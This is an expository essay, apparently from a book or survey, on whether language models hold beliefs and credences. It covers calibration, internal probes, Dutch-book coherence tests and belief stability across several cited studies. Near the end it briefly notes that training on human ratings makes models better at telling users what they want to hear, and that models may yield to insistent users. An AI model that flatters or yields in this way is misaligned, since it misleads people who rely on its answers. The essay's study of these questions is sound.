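When calibration changes between two versions of a model, it can be unclear whether the model's confidence has changed. Kadavath and colleagues found that models they had trained further on people's ratings seemed very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at temperature 1 would give them 0.76 and 0.24 at 2.5. The network computes the same scores at both temperatures, so if the model is a believer at one, it is equally a believer at the other.

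We can't learn the model's credence from the change in temperature either. If we always chose the number that matched the facts better, in this case 0.76, we could never discover that a model was overconfident. Someone who defines credence by the probabilities at temperature 1 will say that the model has a credence of 0.95 and is overconfident, and that the higher temperature hides this.

The change in GPT-4 is harder to interpret because further training altered the network itself. That training may have made the model more confident in its answers, or taught it to commit to one answer whatever its confidence. Calibration plots don't distinguish between these possibilities, and they don't show that GPT-4 became less of a believer. Hofweber and colleagues argued that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, but that further training on people's ratings might give it some. If they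 are right, GPT-4 may have acquired beliefs during the same training that made its calibration worse.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three settings that control how much it reasons before answering. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Reasoning may have improved its answers, its judgement of them, or both, but it would be odd to say that GPT-5 was more of a believer at the standard setting than at the high one.

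### Information about the truth

If a model gives higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones, its probabilities carry information about what is true. If that information isn't in the prompt, it must come from the network. This supports part of the better argument for belief, which required a system to have internal states that register how likely claims are to be true.

Discrimination is better evidence of this than calibration. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts contained information about which conjectures it could settle, even though they were much too high. Someone with a record of its results could correct them by, for example, replacing every forecast between 0.8 and 0.9 with the share of those problems that it settled. Felix's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but no such correction could make them useful for telling one claim from another.

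The number of subjects the information covers also matters. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model could predict which trivia questions it would get right, but it was much worse at this for stories. People also judge their own knowledge better in some fields than in others, so a failure in one field doesn't show that a model lacks belief-like states elsewhere. Success in only one field would make the model more like a chess computer that estimates its chances of winning.

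A system can also carry information without using it. A barometer carries information about whether it will rain, but the farmer, not the barometer, uses it to decide when to cut the hay. Similarly, if a model writes "I am 80% sure" and is right 80% of the time, a reader can use the number to decide whether to check the answer. A functionalist would want to know whether the model itself relies on the same information, for example by looking things up when it is unsure. A calibration test can't show this, because it only compares the model's probabilities with the right answers.

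## Experiments on coherence, action and stability

Researchers test whether a language model uses the information it carries by comparing its probabilities with one another and with its choices, and sometimes by changing its internal states to see what happens. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives four conditions that an internal state should meet before we count it as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

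### Four conditions for a belief-like state

This state is whatever inside the model marks a claim as true or false, or gives it some level of confidence. Researchers look for it with probes. A probe might output 0.97 for "Paris is in France" and 0.04 for "Penguins can fly".

The accuracy condition requires the readings to be mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the facts, such as the locations of cities. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs so well. The condition doesn't cover subjects like free will or the future of the economy, because a model could be wrong about those and still have beliefs.

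Coherence requires the readings to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when the wording of a sentence changes but its meaning doesn't. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The readings must also be "rich". If the method works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should work for the two sentences joined by "and".

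Uniformity requires one method of reading a model's internal state to work on every subject, from cities to numbers. Use requires the model to rely on that state "in a role appropriate for belief" when it produces text. Researchers can test use by changing the state. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true while altering the internal activity that seemed to mark them as true, so that it marked them as false. If a model's answers regularly get worse after such a change, it was probably relying on that activity.

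Meeting one condition isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell built probes for accuracy alone, which judged more than 80% of a set of common facts correctly. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent.

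The probe's reading for a claim is the candidate for the model's credence in it, and the conditions help us decide whether the readings as a whole count as beliefs. Accuracy and coherence also constrain the readings themselves, since known truths should get high readings, and if a claim gets 0.1, its denial should get 0.9. Uniformity and use concern only whether the model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet the conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. This is a degree of being a believer rather than of confidence in a particular claim, so a state could meet the conditions very well and still give a claim 0.1.

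Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it ensures that we can find a model's beliefs on new subjects. They accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because bets are a poor way to measure a model's beliefs. A model can't receive its winnings, and it isn't clear that it would want them. They also doubted that we could find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports an attempt to do so with nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

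The researchers used 500 cases in each of three settings. In one, the model read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the last, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The model answered sixteen separate prompts about each case. Three were about how likely something was, including one that asked for a numerical probability. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

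Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three, and the decisions within each group should get the same answer. In one group, the first prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.25 should screen in the first two cases and take the bet, since its expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. Someone with a credence of 0.15 should refuse all three. Like Ramsey, the researchers varied the stakes while keeping the claim the same.

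They then assumed that a model had one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, and that a higher number made it more likely to screen the patient or take the bet. They estimated this number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the answers. They scored the predictions by checking whether they put pairs of cases that the model had answered differently in the right order. The order was right 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing, and much less often for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers for each case didn't improve the predictions.

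For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers predict a decision with a score of 0.90, the stated probability scores 0.87, and guessing scores 0.50, then the stated probability has 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of their predictive power above chance. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably worse summary of the other answers.

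Weak models also treated equivalent decisions differently. They often needed a higher hidden number to take a bet than to follow the matching rule about probabilities. The paper suggests that these models still have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. It adds that caution about bets need not be irrational. Some people who would carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% would still refuse a bet on rain at favourable odds.

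This experiment yields numbers for both degree of belief and degree of being a believer. The hidden number for a patient is a candidate for the model's credence that the patient has the disease. The success of the predictions measures fit, which on an interpretationist theory bears on whether the model is a believer. However, the experiment covered only single decisions with imaginary stakes. A model might do well here and still act inconsistently in a long task, where it has to remember what it has learned.

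### Whether the probabilities obey the laws

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss, like the two 70p tickets on rain and dry weather, a Dutch book. De Finetti used Dutch books to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. In 2002, Schervish and colleagues used the size of the guaranteed loss to measure how incoherent a set of credences is.

Researchers later applied such tests to language models, and Li, He and Li (2026) recount some of this history in *Beyond Calibration*. Betz and Richardson (2023) tested the coherence of a model's token probabilities before chatbots were the usual subject of such work. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' probability judgements were incoherent in ways that resembled people's. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) searched for Dutch books against models' stated forecasts.

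Li and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off, and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. In 100 of them, the question was whether one sentence showed another to be true, showed it to be false, or did neither. The other 60 were summaries of medical research that supported a yes answer, a no answer or neither. For each label, they asked the models whether it applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did. This let them check the answers against one another without knowing which label was right.

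The probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1. Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Qwen's differed by 0.122 for stated probabilities and 0.293 for token probabilities. Qwen answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs, judged by token probability. For one label, it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 to the claim that it didn't.

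Qwen's stated probabilities erred in the opposite direction, amounting to "yes" to both questions in 47 pairs and "no" to both in only 10. So the incoherence comes partly from the method of measurement, as Li and colleagues conclude. If a person rejected both a claim and its denial 41% of the time, we would wonder whether she had misunderstood the questions or tended to say no whatever she was asked.

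If a model gives 0.11 to a claim and 0.42 to its denial, these two numbers are candidates for credences. Their sum falls short of 1 by 0.47, and this gap measures their incoherence and is not itself a credence. The gap bears on whether the model is a believer only if belief requires coherence, as Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought, though neither required perfect coherence. Li and colleagues tested only one ordinary language model and one wording of each question. When they expressed the same claim as "not X" and as "Y or Z", Qwen's token probabilities differed by 0.106 on average, so sensitivity to wording may explain part of the gap.

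Incoherence also appears in the probabilities that probes read from models' internal states. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to classify statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist. The probe gave each statement a probability for each class, and did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

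The researchers then checked whether the probabilities for *x*, *P* and "Given *x*, *P*" were coherent together. At most 0.21% of the combinations were. For example, in the logic they used, "Given *x*, *P*" can be true only if *P* is true, so a model that gives *P* a probability of 0.70 can't coherently give the conditional 0.73. But the typical adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent set was small, at 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

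The small distances are more informative than the low pass rate, because hardly anyone's exact credences would pass such a test either. But the probe for conditional statements may have contributed some of the coherence, because the researchers trained it on examples labelled according to the same logic. Dies and colleagues say that the readings are estimates and not direct observations of a "uniquely defined latent credence distribution".

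### Stability as firmness

Dies and colleagues mainly studied what happens to a belief when a model considers it alongside other claims. They took every claim that a model didn't reject and checked whether, given that claim, the belief's probability stayed above a threshold. If it stays above the threshold for 170 of 200 such claims, the belief's stability is 0.85. Suppose a model gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo may then be less stable than its belief about Paris.

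Stability measures how firm a belief is. Anna and Ben had the same credence in heads, but Ben's was easier to change. In the models, the probability of a belief typically predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. These figures depend on the probe and on how the researchers estimated the conditional probabilities, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact values.

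To test whether stability predicted behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. Each model judged a statement true or false, and then a simulated user disagreed three times. After each challenge, the researchers recorded how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved in either direction. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only 0.01 to 0.03, and in 24 of the 36 combinations it was within the margin of error.

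The evidence that stability predicts resistance to pressure is consistent but weak. It also doesn't show whether a model is a believer. A person who gives up an opinion after three objections did hold that opinion, and if the objections were good, she was right to give it up. She would have scored very high for stability if she had kept a false belief whatever anyone told her.

### The argument from unstable answers

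Some people take unstable answers, such as affirming a claim in one wording and denying it in another, as a sign that models believe nothing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* mentions critics who think models lack internal coherence because they respond differently to different framings of a problem, or don't act on the probabilities they state.

The instability can be large. In the preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) asked small models about the same claims using yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The two probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 25% of claims with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 13% with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. A trader could profit from such a model in the same way as from Dan, whose credence in heads swung between 0.95 and 0.05.

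There are at least three ways to understand such answers without concluding that the model believes nothing. The model might have a middling credence, a credence that shifts with context, or a borderline belief. They predict different patterns. Suppose we ask about the claim that the Rhine is longer than the Seine, and about its denial, in both languages:

| Explanation | Claim, English | Denial, English | Claim, Russian | Denial, Russian |
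|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credence that shifts with context | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Borderline belief | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The numbers are invented. In the last row, they don't fit together even within one language, and we might get different ones if we asked again.

**A middling credence** explains some changes of answer. If a model should screen patients whose probability of disease is at least 20%, and its credence for one patient is about 0.2, a trivial difference in the prompt might change its decision. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the decisions of strong models came close to following a cutoff in the hidden number, so we would expect most of their reversals to be near it. Jev's probabilities fit this pattern too. For claims it gave between 0.3 and 0.7, its probabilities for the claim and its denial missed adding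 up to 1 by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.018 for claims it gave at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. But a middling credence can't explain why a model gives a claim 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Russian. The model never has the average of the two, 0.55, as its credence, as with Dan's two opinions about the coin.

**Shifting credence.** Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect shifts in a model trained to predict text. Suppose two writers each produce half of the texts on a subject, and one asserts a claim that the other denies. The first writes 80% of the formal texts and the second writes 80% of the chatty ones. A perfect predictor will give the assertion a probability of 0.8 in a formal text and 0.2 in a chatty one. More training text of the same kind won't remove the difference, because the style is evidence of who is writing. It isn't evidence about the claim, though, so someone who takes these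 probabilities for credences will find the model as foolish as Dan. A sceptic can say that the probabilities only reflect which writer is likely to have produced the text.

Shifts that come from a model's own reasoning are easier to accept as changes of opinion. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per setting, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The models' decisions and stated probabilities also generally predicted one another better when they followed the same piece of reasoning. People who think a question through twice can also reach different conclusions. The paper suggests that we should sometimes attribute beliefs to a model in a particular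 conversation, and not to the model in general.

**Borderline belief** is the best description when no credence fits, even for a single context. Dragonevskiy measured the profit a trader could guarantee from Qwen2.5-7B, which could be at most 0.5 per unit staked. The typical profit was 0 for claims about capital cities and about which of two people was older, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. It would be misleading to say that this model believed one river was longer than another, and perhaps also to say that it had a credence of 0.5.

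But this doesn't show that the model believes nothing, just as Ellen's in-between belief about Spanish nouns didn't show that she believed nothing. Qwen2.5-7B's consistent answers about capitals still count as evidence of belief, despite its bad answers about rivers. The sceptic's conclusion would require a model that was unstable on every subject and in no learnable pattern. The weakest models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* come closer to this than the strongest, whose decisions followed from one number per case.

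A believer may not need stable beliefs either. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave stability out of their conditions because philosophers disagree about whether even rational people must keep their beliefs constant. Someone whose opinion changed every hour for no reason would be a poor thinker, but she might still have an opinion each hour.

The instability may also be a measurement error. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one of the lettered answers was a Cyrillic letter that the software confused with the beginning of the Russian word for "true". This reversed some of the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run. Qwen3.8-27B mostly stopped rejecting both a claim and its denial when it stated its probabilities in words. A model that gives way to an insistent user may likewise have changed its answer without changing any beliefs it has. Herrmann and Levinstein note that training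 on people's ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

### Calculators, people and fitted numbers

Neither instability nor coherence shows whether a model has beliefs. A system that gave 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X" for every text would pass all of Li and colleagues' tests, but, as they point out, its answers would contain no information about the text.

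Researchers can also train a model to be coherent. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could be sure of making by betting with it. The typical profit from betting on a claim and its denial fell from 0.237 to 0.003. In two of the four runs, however, the model became coherent but less accurate. Sometimes it gave every claim a probability of 0.5, and sometimes extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

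Dragonevskiy then repeated the training while also rewarding the model for accurate probabilities on known facts. The typical profit fell to 0.0015, and the model got 84.8% of new factual questions right, about the same as a model trained on the facts alone. So trained coherence can go together with accuracy. Being taught doesn't make it fake, since people also learn to be more consistent at school. But once developers train on a test of coherence, a good score is weaker evidence of anything else.

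A more troublesome case is a calculator that estimates the risk of kidney disease from factors such as age and blood pressure. Suppose a programmer adds rules for turning the risk into decisions about screening and bets. One number would then predict all sixteen answers, so the calculator would beat GPT-5.6 Terra on the kidney cases, yet few people would call it a believer. It would fail completely on Werewolf, whereas the strongest language models did well in all three settings. The statistical model also predicted their decisions in a setting that it hadn't learned from. Dennett's definition of a believer requires prediction to be voluminous as well as reliable, and the calculator's behavior is only reliably predictable. This won't persuade someone who thinks that a thousand such calculators in one box would still believe nothing.

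Defenders of model belief often reply to evidence of incoherence by pointing out that people are incoherent too. Psychologists have found that when people judge three or more possibilities that cover every case, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average for the three labels, while Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities added up to 0.71. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial added up to almost exactly 1. If more coherence made something more of a believer, GPT-5 might be more of a believer than people are.

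This reply works against anyone who says that incoherent models can't have beliefs, unless they are willing to say the same of people. But it gives us no reason to think that models have beliefs. We think people have beliefs because we have watched them look for their keys, warn their friends and change their plans when it rains, not because they do well in probability tests.

The last difficulty is that the hidden number in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* might sum up a model's habits of answering without being anything that produces the answers. Similarly, a statistician can give each pupil in a school one number for "ability" that predicts their marks in sixteen exams. That number may be useful even if nothing in a pupil's head corresponds to it, because it sums up many separate skills that tend to go together. The paper grants that a sceptic could accept all its results and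 still deny that they are evidence of belief.

This will not trouble interpretationists, for whom a credence can be nothing more than a number that predicts behaviour well enough across enough situations. Representationalists and functionalists need more, which they could get by combining the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could find the internal state that a probe reads as a model's confidence that a patient has kidney disease, raise it, and ask all sixteen questions again. If the stated probability, the screening decisions and the bets all changed as a higher hidden number predicts, we would have good evidence that the number corresponds to something the model uses. If only the stated probability changed, the number would look more like the pupils' "ability".
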